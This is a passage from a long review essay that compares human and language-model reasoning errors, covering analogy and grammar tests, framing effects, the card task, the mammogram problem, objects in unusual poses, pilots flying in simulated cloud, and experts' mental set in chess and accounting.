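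Lewis and Mitchell answer that people can solve the problem above by grasping what "next" means in the new alphabet, without knowing that p is the 21st letter. Numbering the letters also turns the problem into 21 22 23 24 becoming 21 22 23 25, which is as familiar as the ordinary alphabet. The code would then remove the unfamiliarity the test was designed to measure. Millière and Rathkopf are more sympathetic to the counting explanation. They point out that people also have to track how many steps to take, but can look back at the printed alphabet while doing so.

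The experiment with code cannot settle this, because GPT-4 typically reasoned at length before answering when it used code, but had to give only the answer when it didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra reasoning. Counting is also a poor explanation of failures on one-place problems, since GPT-4 could name the next letter in Lewis and Mitchell's check on reading the alphabet.

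Counting does not explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. In their digit-grid problems, the solver works out a rule and fills in a blank, normally at the bottom right. When they moved the blank, people's accuracy rose from 72% to 77%, while GPT-4's fell from 81% to 48%. GPT-4 could correctly locate the blank in all nine positions of a simple grid. Its drop in accuracy is better evidence of brittleness than the letter-string results, though here too it had to answer without writing out any intermediate steps.

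All of these scores come from models released between 2022 and early 2024. Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models such as o1 to later research, and *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still relies on the results for GPT-3 to GPT-4. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested small recent models with the ordinary alphabet. Given two examples, they solved most problems where the last letter moves forward, but when the first letter moved back, one model got that letter right only 24% of the time. None of these studies shows how a current reasoning model would do with a shuffled alphabet. Thinking improved results on nested sentences, which is a reason not to assume that such a model would still do worse than people.

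### The double standard, from the other side

Critics of the models also accuse their defenders of bias. Dentella and colleagues asked 80 people and three models whether single sentences were grammatical, and the models did worse. Hu and colleagues argued for instead comparing the probabilities a model assigns to a grammatical sentence and a matching ungrammatical one, and on this measure the models did almost perfectly. Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, call this a double standard, because the people judged single sentences while the models were tested on pairs. They looked for a single cutoff in probability that would separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Across 13 models, the best cutoff was right only 55% to 61% of the time. They also object to how Hu and colleagues scored replies. Models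 were supposed to answer C for a correct sentence and N for an incorrect one, but Hu and colleagues accepted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a C.

The complaint about marking is fair, since few people would get credit for that reply. The cutoff is weaker evidence, because a sentence can be improbable just because it is long or contains rare words. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews work in which researchers had to correct for length and word frequency before models' probabilities matched people's ratings well. Leivada and colleagues tried averaging over the words in each sentence, but this did not help. They also reply that people can judge a sentence without a matched sentence to compare it with.

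This matters for the claim that models judge sentences as people do, which requires the same task and the same marking for both. It matters less for the claim that a model registers whether a verb agrees with its subject. Psychologists often test infants and adults with different procedures, and they can also test models and people differently if each procedure measures the ability in question. Hu and colleagues made both kinds of claim, and the criticism is much stronger against their claim that the models' abilities are human-like.

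Leivada and colleagues also use Guest and Martin's (2023) argument that a model may match people on a task without having the same capacity, just as a clock that shows the right time may be broken. The argument is valid, and Lampinen's results do not show that Chinchilla processes nested sentences as people do. Lappin thinks it probably does not, because a language model has near-perfect access to everything it has read, while people's limited memory forces them to filter. But matching performance can still be good evidence of an ability, just as a clock that is right at fifty randomly chosen moments is almost certainly not stopped.

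Leivada and colleagues apply similar caution to failures, and say that failure on one task does not predict failure on all of them.

### The removal test

Someone defending a claim of ability can excuse any failure by appealing to hidden competence. Lampinen notes that critics of Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance have long called claims about competence unfalsifiable. Such a claim becomes unfalsifiable when the defender names an obstacle only after each failure, never says what would happen without it, and names another when the first turns out not to matter.

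Researchers can address this by naming the auxiliary factor in advance, removing it, and checking whether the failure disappears. Millière and Rathkopf require that the factor actually lower performance and be conceptually separate from the ability being tested. Removing the factor also must not supply the ability. For example, LOOK-UP fails on 2.5 seconds because the entry is missing. Adding the entry fixes that failure, but the program will still fail on 2.6 seconds. The researcher therefore has to use fresh questions, and ideally also give the same help to a system known to lack the ability, to check that the help alone does not produce success.

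Suppose that capable systems fail a question 60% of the time in poor conditions and 10% of the time in good ones, while incapable systems fail 90% of the time in both. With even prior odds, a failure makes it 60% likely that the system lacks the ability if conditions were poor (90 to 60), and 90% likely if they were good (90 to 10). A failure is therefore stronger evidence against the ability once an obstacle has been removed. A defender can always name another obstacle, but each time the system still fails after one is removed, we should be less confident that it has the ability.

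Lampinen's study passes this test well. He named the missing orientation, supplied it without using the hardest pattern, and most of the errors disappeared. The code experiment is less conclusive, because Lewis and Mitchell can object that numbering the letters does part of the task for the model. For the moved blank, the next step is to let the model reason before it answers. If it still fails, that would be much better evidence that it lacks the ability.

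People should face the same test. Letting them reread a text raised their scores on comprehension questions, so some of their errors were failures of memory. A second try at everyday cause-and-effect questions helped much less because people tended to repeat their mistakes, so momentary slips cannot explain most of those errors. In Lewis and Mitchell's study, people's accuracy fell from 75% to 36% when a letter-string problem included one extra complication, such as a longer string or a reversed order. Some of the wrong answers may follow a different but valid rule, as 39% of people's errors did in the earlier version of the study. Until someone identifies and removes an obstacle behind the rest, those errors count against people's ability to solve such problems, as they would count against a model's.

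The same goes for the claim that people's grammar allows unlimited nesting. Madhusudan and colleagues write that any linguistics undergraduate can diagram a sentence with two levels of nesting, but they give no measurements. Researchers could give students paper, unlimited time, and sentences with four, five and six levels. If the students still often mixed up who chased whom, limited memory would no longer be a convincing excuse for their mistakes.

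## Framing effects and trick questions in people

Psychologists have spent decades collecting questions that trip up ordinary adults. Some have a right answer that most people miss. Others have no right answer, but people choose differently when the question is reworded and the facts stay the same, which is called a framing effect.

How much these errors reveal about understanding depends on their cause. A person may misread the question, answer the question the asker seems to have meant, answer quickly without checking, or lack the knowledge the question requires. Only the lack of knowledge is plainly a failure of understanding.

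### Choices that change with the wording

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students at two North American universities to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between Program A, under which "200 people will be saved", and Program B, which had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. Another group of 155 chose between Program C, under which "400 people will die", and Program D, which had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although it has the same outcome as A.

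Each student saw only one version, so none gave inconsistent answers. But if the two groups were alike, at most 22% of people would pick the sure program under both wordings, and at least half would switch. Tversky and Kahneman explain the switch by how people value gains and losses. Each further life saved adds less value than the one before, so saving 200 people for certain seems better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600. Each further death adds less pain, so 400 certain deaths seem worse than a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths.

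In 2014 the Many Labs project, led by Richard Klein, repeated the experiment with 36 samples totaling more than 6,000 people. The wording still affected people's answers, but the effect was about half as large as in 1981.

Some psychologists doubt that the two descriptions mean the same thing to ordinary readers. David Mandel argued in 2014 that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. When he wrote "exactly 200", the framing effect disappeared. Two years later, Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin removed the ambiguity in other ways and still found the effect. Reading the number as a minimum therefore probably explains some of the switching, but not all of it.

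It does not explain another problem from the 1981 paper, in which 150 people made two choices at once:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000

Most readers will want the sure gain and the risky loss, as 73% of the participants did. Together, these two choices give a 25% chance to win $240 and a 75% chance to lose $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance to win $250 and a 75% chance to lose $750, which is $10 better whether you win or lose. When 86 other people saw the combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one. Most people in the first group had not added the two decisions together. A version with real money gave similar results.

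The best-known medical example comes from McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky (1982). In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, they asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read survival figures and others read the same outcomes as deaths. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) print both versions in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*. In the survival version, 90 of 100 surgery patients survive the operation, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five, compared with 100, 77 and 22 for radiation. The other version gives 10, 32 and 66 deaths for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. Of those who read about survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. The effect was no smaller for experienced physicians than for patients.

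Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, suspected that people misread the death figures. These are running totals, so the 32 patients who die within a year include the 10 who die in surgery. A reader who takes each number as new information will add them up and get 108 deaths among 100 patients, and several participants complained about this. In a replication with 150 students, 81% chose surgery when they read about survival and 20% when they read about deaths. The shift was significant among medical and statistics students as well as others. Macchi and Zulato then reworded the figures for 90 new students, so that 10 die, "22 more" within a year and "34 more" within five. With this wording, 73% chose surgery in the survival version and 71% in the mortality version.

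This is good evidence that most of the shift in their own replications came from misreading, though it is weaker evidence about the original study, where the shift was only 26 points. With about 45 people per group, the test of the rewritten version could have missed a true framing effect of up to about 20 points. But in a further test with 430 people, all of whom read about deaths, 52% of those given running totals thought the numbers were wrong, compared with about 11% of those given separate figures.

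### Odd questions and quick answers

In 1981, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Roughly half answered "two", although Noah built the ark. The researchers had warned participants that some questions might contain a mistake, had them read the questions aloud, and confirmed afterwards that they knew the story.

One explanation is that people answer the question the asker must have meant, which is usually helpful. The warning counts against this, because it told participants to report the mistake rather than repair it. Lynne Reder and Gail Kusbit found in 1991 that people told to look for such errors still missed many, and that people told to ignore them answered faster. If people were noticing the error and politely correcting it, they should have spotted it easily when asked. More likely, readers accept a name that fits well enough.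 Moses, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure associated with water, whereas readers notice the error if the name is Nixon.

People make a different kind of error when they answer quickly on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short problems that Shane Frederick published in 2005. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Most people think of ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is five cents, which makes the bat $1.05.

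Frederick gave the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test to 3,428 people, mostly students at American universities. They averaged 1.24 correct answers, a third got none right, and 17% got all three. People who gave the wrong answer of ten cents to the bat-and-ball problem guessed that 92% of others would solve it, while those who correctly answered five cents guessed 62%. People do much better when a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is the same and the numbers are harder, but no wrong answer comes immediately to mind. Many people who answer ten cents can therefore do the algebra but don't check their answer.

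People can also answer quickly from what they already believe. For example, this argument can seem valid because its conclusion is believable: no addictive things are inexpensive, some cigarettes are inexpensive, therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion does not follow, since the premises would still be true if all addictive things were expensive cigarettes and some cheap cigarettes were not addictive. The mistake is easier to see in an argument of the same form: no millionaires are hard workers, some rich people are hard workers, therefore some millionaires are not rich.

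*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) reports three experiments in which people judged whether believable and unbelievable conclusions followed from their premises. In one set of results, given in Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015), people accepted 92% of believable conclusions whether or not they followed. They accepted 46% of unbelievable conclusions that followed and 8% of those that did not. The pattern is less extreme when averaged over the three experiments, where people accepted 71% of the believable conclusions that did not follow. People did reason about the arguments, but mainly when they found the conclusions unbelievable.

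*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, describes two main explanations for belief bias. People may check the logic only when a conclusion seems wrong, or they may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. The first error would be a failure to check a quick answer, and the second is closer to a gap in knowledge. What participants said while reasoning fits the first explanation somewhat better. *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task* notes that participants who started from the conclusion were more swayed by belief, while those who started from the premises reasoned better.

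Some apparent errors of logic may also be misreadings. In *The belief-bias effect in formal reasoning*, Revlin, Leirer and colleagues (1980) could explain 80% of people's decisions in one experiment by assuming that people reasoned correctly from their own interpretation of the premises. This standard is generous, because an unusual interpretation can hide a mistake.

### The card task and the mammogram

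Four cards on a table show D, K, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether this rule is true of them: if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other?

To test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, the cards to turn over are the D and the 7, because only a D without a 3 can break the rule, and the 7 may have a D on its back. People usually turn over the D alone, or the D and the 3. Turning over the 3 doesn't help, because the rule holds whatever letter is behind it. Peter Wason introduced the task in the 1960s. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017) combined 228 experiments on it in *The Wason Selection Task*, grouping the results by the kind of rule and counting only the four most common selections.

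| Kind of rule | Experiments | Share choosing the right two cards |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, such as letters and numbers | 104 | 19% |
| Everyday, such as destinations and transport | 44 | 29% |
| Rules that someone might be breaking | 80 | 64% |

The shares overstate success because they leave out rarer selections. In one abstract experiment that Ragni and colleagues report in full, 20 of 351 people (under 6%) chose the right two cards.

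The rules in the last row of the table resemble "anyone drinking beer must be over 21." Each of four cards shows a person's drink or age, and the task is to find under-age drinkers. Nautilus reports that 75% of participants solved it in a 1982 experiment by Richard Griggs and James Cox. Every student solved it in the class demonstrations described in Language Log's *The Wason selection test*. This is a content effect, a change in accuracy caused by a problem's subject matter when its logical structure stays the same.

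The letter and bar versions differ slightly in structure, though, because participants test whether a rule is true in the letter version but take the rule for granted and look for who is breaking it in the bar version. Realistic content alone helps less reliably. *Facilitation of reasoning by realism* (1979) found no benefit from it in any of five experiments. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* reports that a rule about postage for sealed envelopes helped British participants but not Americans. It seems to have helped people who remembered such a rule.

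Researchers disagree about why people fail the abstract version. Ragni and colleagues count at least 15 theories and call this embarrassing for cognitive science. Misreading the rule explains few of the failures. Someone who took it to mean that D and 3 always go together would need to turn over all four cards, and only 19 of the 351 participants did. Khemlani (2018), in *50 years of the selection task*, summarizes the account that Ragni and colleagues prefer, in which people use intuition to pick the cards that match the rule and deliberation to pick those that could refute it. On this account the error begins as a quick answer, but more than 80% of people miss the counterexample, so many of them probably do not know how to test a rule.

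Knowledge also seems to be missing when people interpret medical tests. Suppose that 1% of women who have a routine mammogram have breast cancer, and that the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Many people say that a woman who tests positive has about an 80% chance of having cancer, but the right answer is 7.8%. In *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, Eddy (1982) concluded that many physicians make major errors when they interpret mammogram results.

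### What each failure says about understanding

| Item | Likeliest cause of the error | Does failure count against understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | Partly a cooperative reading; partly different attitudes to gains and losses | Hardly, since neither choice is wrong |
| Two money decisions | Quick answers that people never add together | Hardly, since everyone sees the better total |
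| Lung cancer | Misreading running totals | Not for those who misread |
| Moses | A loose or cooperative reading | No |
| Bat and ball | A quick answer left unchecked | Little, for those who can solve the banana version |
| Syllogism | A quick answer; perhaps confusion about "follows" | Somewhat |
| Cards | A quick answer, then a gap in knowledge | Yes, about how to test a rule |
| Mammogram | A gap in knowledge | Yes, about how probabilities combine |

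Someone who had never heard of the ark could not answer "two", so that mistake is evidence of knowing the story. A wrong answer to the bat and ball problem is harder to interpret, because it could come from someone who cannot do the algebra. Giving the same person the banana version would show whether they can.

Even when a failure reveals a gap in understanding, the gap may be narrow. A person who turns over the wrong cards in the card task still understands "if" well enough to keep a promise or follow a recipe. Critics who conclude from a machine's errors that it understands nothing about a subject would have to explain why they don't conclude the same about most adults, who also get the card task wrong.

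### Whether expertise protects

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested the effect of expertise most directly, by studying professional philosophers. They used versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley at the cost of one life, such as by switching the trolley to another track or by pushing a man into its path. People who consider the push first tend to judge the switch more harshly. In a 2012 study of several hundred philosophers, this order effect was about as large as in people without philosophical training. Many of the philosophers then endorsed general moral principles that fitted the judgments their order had encouraged.

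In their 2015 follow-up, they added the disease problem and told some participants to take time and consider other ways of describing the case. This did not help, and neither did familiarity with framing effects, a stable prior opinion, or expertise on the issue. These philosophers surely understood the cases, and they had reflected on them more than almost anyone.

The dissertation *Human decision-making in medicine* found that physicians showed the usual framing effect when choosing treatment for haemophilia patients, but not for intravenous drug users. A physician who seems unaffected by framing in one scenario may therefore be affected in another with the same numbers.

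Ability does help on problems with a right answer that can be checked. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 48% of Frederick's participants solved all three problems, nearly three times the overall rate, but more than half of these highly selected students still missed at least one.

### Gigerenzer's defence of human reason

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer holds that many of these errors result from the way experimenters present information, and that people reason well when it comes in a form suited to their minds. His main example is natural frequencies, which are the counts a person would gather by observing cases one at a time. In the mammogram problem, this means that 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer, 8 of those 10 test positive, and 95 of the other 990 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, or 7.8% as before.

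In 1995 Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave 60 students Bayesian reasoning problems. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when the problems used standard percentages and in 46% when they used natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage later reported that the same change raised correct reasoning from 10% to 46% among 48 physicians.

These are large gains, but even with natural frequencies more than half the answers were wrong. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found average accuracy of about 4% with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. Better wording thus reveals that some people have an ability that percentages had hidden, but most people in these studies fail with either format.

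Gigerenzer applied a similar argument to the card task. In 1992 he and Klaus Hug tested the rule that an employee who works at the weekend gets a day off during the week. Participants who took the employee's side looked for people who had worked the weekend without getting a day off, which is also the logically correct selection. Those who took the employer's side mostly looked for people who had taken a day off without working the weekend, which is a sensible way to catch cheats but does not test the rule as stated. Success with the beer rule may therefore reflect an everyday skill in spotting cheats more than a grasp of "if", which makes it poor evidence that people understand the logic.

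Other defenders argue that wording carries information. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie pointed out in 2006 that speakers choose between equivalent descriptions for a reason. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" has some evidence that it was. A doctor who says that 10 in 100 patients die in surgery may likewise be hinting that this is a lot. A patient can reasonably react to that hint, but in an experiment the wording is assigned at random and the hint is false.

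This argument works best for the disease problem and for treatment choices. It does not apply to the two money decisions, where most people chose the worse combination and no hint could have made it better. It also does not apply to the bat and ball problem, where the wording suggests a wrong answer but contains nothing false.

### Whether the defence also covers machines

Natural frequencies help partly because they need less arithmetic. Percentages have to be multiplied and then combined, while counts need one addition and one division. A machine that can make a mistake at any step would benefit for the same reason, so if it fails with percentages and succeeds with counts, its failure is as excusable as the physicians'.

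The argument that wording carries information applies to language models to the extent that they learned from the writing of people who choose their words for a reason. If a model has learned that "half empty" suggests a glass that was once full, it may be right to answer differently when it reads "half full". The argument does not justify answering differently after an uninformative change, such as reordering hearts, clubs and spades in a list or renaming the characters in an arithmetic problem.

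Gigerenzer's appeal to suitable conditions is harder to apply to language models. The conditions that suit people are those in which they learned and, in his view, those in which human minds evolved. A language model learned from text, so a textbook problem in percentages may be more familiar to it than a count of patients. If unfamiliarity excuses failure, it excuses any model that succeeds on common versions of a problem and fails on rare ones, which is the pattern critics call brittle. But people who solve the beer version and fail the one with letters and numbers show the same pattern. Gigerenzer can defend their rationality, because the beer version is closer to the problems they actually face, but he cannot claim that their performance is robust.

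A critic who excuses the human errors must therefore excuse machine errors on the same grounds, provided that removing the obstacle also removes the errors. Macchi and Zulato showed this for people by rewriting the numbers, and researchers can test it for machines by rewording a misleading question.

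## Skilled people and experts in unfamiliar conditions

Studying skilled people is a better test of whether understanding makes performance robust than asking trick questions, which lead people into errors on tasks they rarely practise. Years of successful practice are good evidence that skilled people understand their work. Researchers can change the conditions and see how much of the skill remains, provided they can tell which conditions are unfamiliar.

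### What counts as unfamiliar for a person

Machine-learning researchers call an input unfamiliar if it lies outside the training distribution, meaning it is unlike the examples the system learned from. An image-recognition network learned from a stored collection of pictures, so someone could in principle search the collection for lawnmowers seen from below. Such a search is harder for language models because their developers rarely publish the training text, but a record of that text exists.

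Nobody has a complete record of what a person has seen. People move their eyes about three times a second, so a 20-year-old has had more than a billion glances at the world, and no one knows how many were at the underside of a lawnmower. People also keep learning during an experiment, so the tenth unusual picture is less unfamiliar than the first, whereas a model's parameters normally stay fixed during a test. Someone who has never seen an upside-down stretcher has also turned over thousands of other objects, and that experience can help them recognize it.

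Researchers need to identify unfamiliar conditions without relying on how well people perform in them. Otherwise, it would be true by definition that people fail in unfamiliar conditions. Some use sights that people rarely see, such as upside-down faces, or randomly generate material that nobody can have studied. Others use records of experience, such as a pilot's logbook or a chess player's rating, or create familiarity by giving people practice in the laboratory.

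Changing the rules of a game also raises the question of whether the result is an unfamiliar version of the game or a new one. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, argue that it is a new game, so a bridge champion who struggles with altered rules is not an expert failing at bridge. Kilov (2021), in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, replies to this kind of objection in a note, arguing that not every change of rules creates a new domain, since the rules of chess have themselves changed over time. Kilov's reply is more convincing. If every change made a new domain, no expert could ever fail within a domain, and a defender of language models could excuse any failure in the same way. A better question is how much of the expert's knowledge still applies after the change.

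### Faces and objects at odd angles

In 1969 Robert Yin asked people to study pictures of faces, houses, aeroplanes and other things usually seen one way up, and then to pick out the ones they had studied. People remembered every kind of picture less well upside down, but the loss was much larger for faces, which went from being the easiest kind to recognize to the hardest.

One explanation is that long practice with upright faces teaches people to see them as wholes, and that this way of seeing fails when a face is upside down. Rhea Diamond and Susan Carey reported in 1986 that dog experts had a similar difficulty with upside-down dogs, which would mean that the difficulty comes with expertise. Rachel Robbins and Elinor McKone did not find the effect when they tested dog experts in 2007, so faces, which nearly all adults have practice recognizing, are safer evidence.

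*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compared people with machines on 147 images of 51 ordinary objects, such as a violin and a parachute. The images were made from three-dimensional computer models, with some objects upright and some rotated. For each image, the viewer chose between two names. Twelve people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds, followed by flickering coloured noise to stop them processing the image further. They then saw the images again with no time limit and took about two seconds on average.

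| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image-recognition networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Guessing alone would score 50%, so these figures understate the differences. If people guess whenever they do not recognize an object, a score of 69.8% means that they recognized about 40% of the rotated objects and guessed right on half of the other 60%. By the same calculation, they recognized about 80% of the upright objects at 40 milliseconds, and about 98% of the rotated ones with unlimited viewing time.

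Rotation therefore makes people much worse at recognizing objects when they have only a glimpse, but hardly affects them when they have two seconds. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) cites Pierre Jolicoeur's earlier finding that people take longer to recognize an object the further it is turned from upright. The extra time may let signals pass back and forth between parts of the brain, or let evidence build up. The image networks process every picture in a fixed number of steps, so a longer look would not help them.

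The gap in the table between people and the five networks is wider than it would be for poses chosen at random, because Ollikka and colleagues chose nearly half of the rotated images on the basis that another network, EfficientNet, had got them wrong. The five networks scored only 54% on these images. On the rotated images that EfficientNet got right, they scored 80%, still well below people's near-perfect score. The gap does not extend to every machine, since Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model trained on text as well as images, came within about a point of people who had unlimited time.

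### Pilots in simulated cloud

In the early 1950s, private pilots without instrument training were dying after flying into cloud. Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron (1954), in *180-Degree Turn Experiment*, took 20 such pilots, aged 19 to 60, up in a single-engine Beechcraft Bonanza, which none of them had flown alone. Each pilot wore blue goggles behind amber windows, which together blocked the view outside but left the instruments readable. The test ended and an instructor took over when the pilot stalled, banked at more than 45 degrees, exceeded normal fast cruising speed or plainly lost height or direction for some time.

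All 20 pilots reached one of these conditions. They took 178 seconds on average, with a range of 20 seconds to eight minutes, and seven took little more than a minute. Nineteen went into what pilots call a graveyard spiral, and the other pulled the nose up until the aircraft was about to stall.

Bryan and colleagues describe how the spiral develops. The aircraft begins to turn in cloud, and the pilot fails to notice or correct it. The bank steepens, the nose drops and the speed rises. The pilot pulls back on the controls to slow down, as he would in clear weather with the wings level, but in a bank this tightens the turn, so the nose drops further and the speed rises again. He then pulls harder, which makes the spiral worse.

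To make the test hard, the researchers covered three instruments, including the artificial horizon, which shows whether the wings are level, and loaded the aircraft in the least stable way the rules allowed. Three minutes is therefore a poor estimate of how long a pilot would last in a familiar, fully equipped aircraft. It is more informative that all 20 lost control. The pilots could fly, and the aircraft responded to its controls as usual, but their skill depended on seeing the ground or the horizon.

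### Chess masters and random positions

Chess gives the most precise measurements, because players have official ratings and the experimenter controls the board. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, all three placed only a few correctly, and the master's advantage disappeared.

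Chase and Simon explained this by chunks, familiar groups of pieces that a master remembers as one item, much as a reader remembers a word rather than its letters. Random boards contain few such groups. The result became a standard example of how narrow expertise is. *How Experts Differ from Novices*, a textbook chapter, similarly attributes expertise to acquired knowledge, which shapes what experts notice and remember, rather than to a better general memory.

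Chase and Simon had tested only three people. In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed later experiments with random positions and found that strong players usually still had a small advantage. Even a random board contains some familiar groups of pieces by chance, and a master knows more of them.

Chess masters' recall of random positions is weak evidence that their expertise is brittle. Scrambling a position removes the relations between pieces that a master understands, so understanding chess should not help anyone remember it. Masters also recall these positions no worse than beginners do.

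### When a familiar solution hides a better one

Knowledge can also make people overlook something they would otherwise find. Abraham Luchins demonstrated this in 1942 with water jars. In a typical problem, you have jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units and have to measure out 100. You fill the 127 jar, pour off 21 once and 3 twice, and 100 are left. Luchins gave people five problems they could solve this way, then problems such as measuring 20 units with jars of 23, 49 and 3. The old method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but 23 − 3 is much shorter.

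More than 80% of Luchins's participants missed the short method, according to the summary in Bilalić and colleagues. He then set a problem that only a short method could solve, such as measuring 25 units with jars of 28, 76 and 3. Of the people who had done the five introductory problems, 64% failed it, compared with 5% of a group who had not. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

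People who have just solved five puzzles are not experts, so Bilalić and colleagues looked for the effect in chess. They asked 34 players, all at least three standard deviations above the average rated player, to find the shortest way to win from one position. A well-known sequence called smothered mate wins in five moves, while a less familiar one wins in three. Players who missed the shorter win then saw the same position with one black bishop moved, which made smothered mate impossible but left the three-move win.

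| Players | Found the three-move win | Found it after the bishop moved | Other experts' forecast for the original position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grandmasters | 100% | not needed | not reported |
| 6 international masters | 50% | 100% | 86% |
| 11 masters | 18% | 100% | 74% |
| 11 candidate masters | 0% | 100% | 59% |

Twelve strong players who had seen both solutions made the forecasts. They badly underestimated the effect, and one said that no master would miss the shorter win. Studying the first position before seeing the second may have helped the experts. But the solution was not very hard, since 63% of a group of club players about two standard deviations above average found it when they saw only the second position.

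The players who missed the shorter win all searched for it for about eight or nine seconds after finding smothered mate. Those who found it searched for about as long, so effort did not explain the difference. *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes a later experiment in which expert players' eye movements showed that their first idea kept drawing their attention to the parts of the board that fitted it, even while they believed they were looking for alternatives.

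A second experiment in the 2008 paper used more ordinary positions, in which the familiar move was good but another was better. Grandmasters and international masters found the better move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. Again, everyone who missed the better move found it once the position was altered so that the familiar one no longer worked. Players three standard deviations weaker than each group, who saw only the altered positions, found the better move 91%, 66% and 47% of the time. The familiar move had lowered each group's performance by about three standard deviations of skill, roughly the difference between a candidate master and an average club player.

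The strongest players get past the familiar solution most often, so knowledge does not simply make people rigid. Bilalić and colleagues also gave the original positions to several players below candidate master, who did worse than the candidate masters. The familiar solution lowered performance at every level, but less knowledgeable players never did better than more knowledgeable ones.

### Experts who do worse than novices

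A few studies report that novices beat experts, but some of the best-known examples are weak. In 1989 Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had expert and novice bridge players play against a computer under altered rules. Changes to the game's appearance troubled the novices more, while changes to its structure troubled the experts more. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) describes the structural change as a new bidding procedure. The experts still outplayed the novices under the new rules. Players who start at a higher level also have more to lose, so a larger drop in performance is not clear proof of greater rigidity.

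Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt reported in 1995 that waitresses and bartenders, who carry liquids all day, were worse than others at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container. A better-controlled replication two years later found the opposite. Wiley's own experiment used word puzzles in which people look for one word that goes with three others. For "plate", "broken" and "shot" the answer is "glass", but a baseball fan may get stuck on "home plate". People who knew more about baseball did worse on puzzles with misleading baseball associations like this one. This is convincing evidence that knowledge can interfere with a task, though knowing baseball does not make anyone an expert at word puzzles.

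Accountants are a better example. Wiley cites a 1991 study by Garry Marchant and colleagues in which participants read about a tax law that disallowed some standard business deductions and then had to apply it. Expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply it correctly. Bilalić and colleagues' complaint about experts who leave their field does not apply here, because tax law is the accountants' own subject and its rules often change. The novices had no habit of allowing the deductions and only needed to follow what they had just read.

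One famous expert failure only appears to belong in this section. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look through five chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule, in the last scan. Twenty of the 24 did not report seeing it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. This is inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is elsewhere.

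But Drew and colleagues also tested 25 people with no medical training, and none of them saw the gorilla. The radiologists did slightly better, with four out of 24 seeing it, so the failure was caused by searching for small white spots, not by expertise. The radiologists also found 55% of the nodules, against 12% for the untrained group.

In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in one of the prints of a fingerprint-matching task, and professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss it when it was large. Robson and Tangen do not regard this as a flaw, because the gorilla was largely irrelevant to the match and experts are good at filtering out what does not matter. They are probably right in this case, but filtering becomes a fault when experts overlook something important. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* notes that radiologists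 who find one abnormality in an image can become less likely to notice others.

### Routine experts, adaptive experts and intuition

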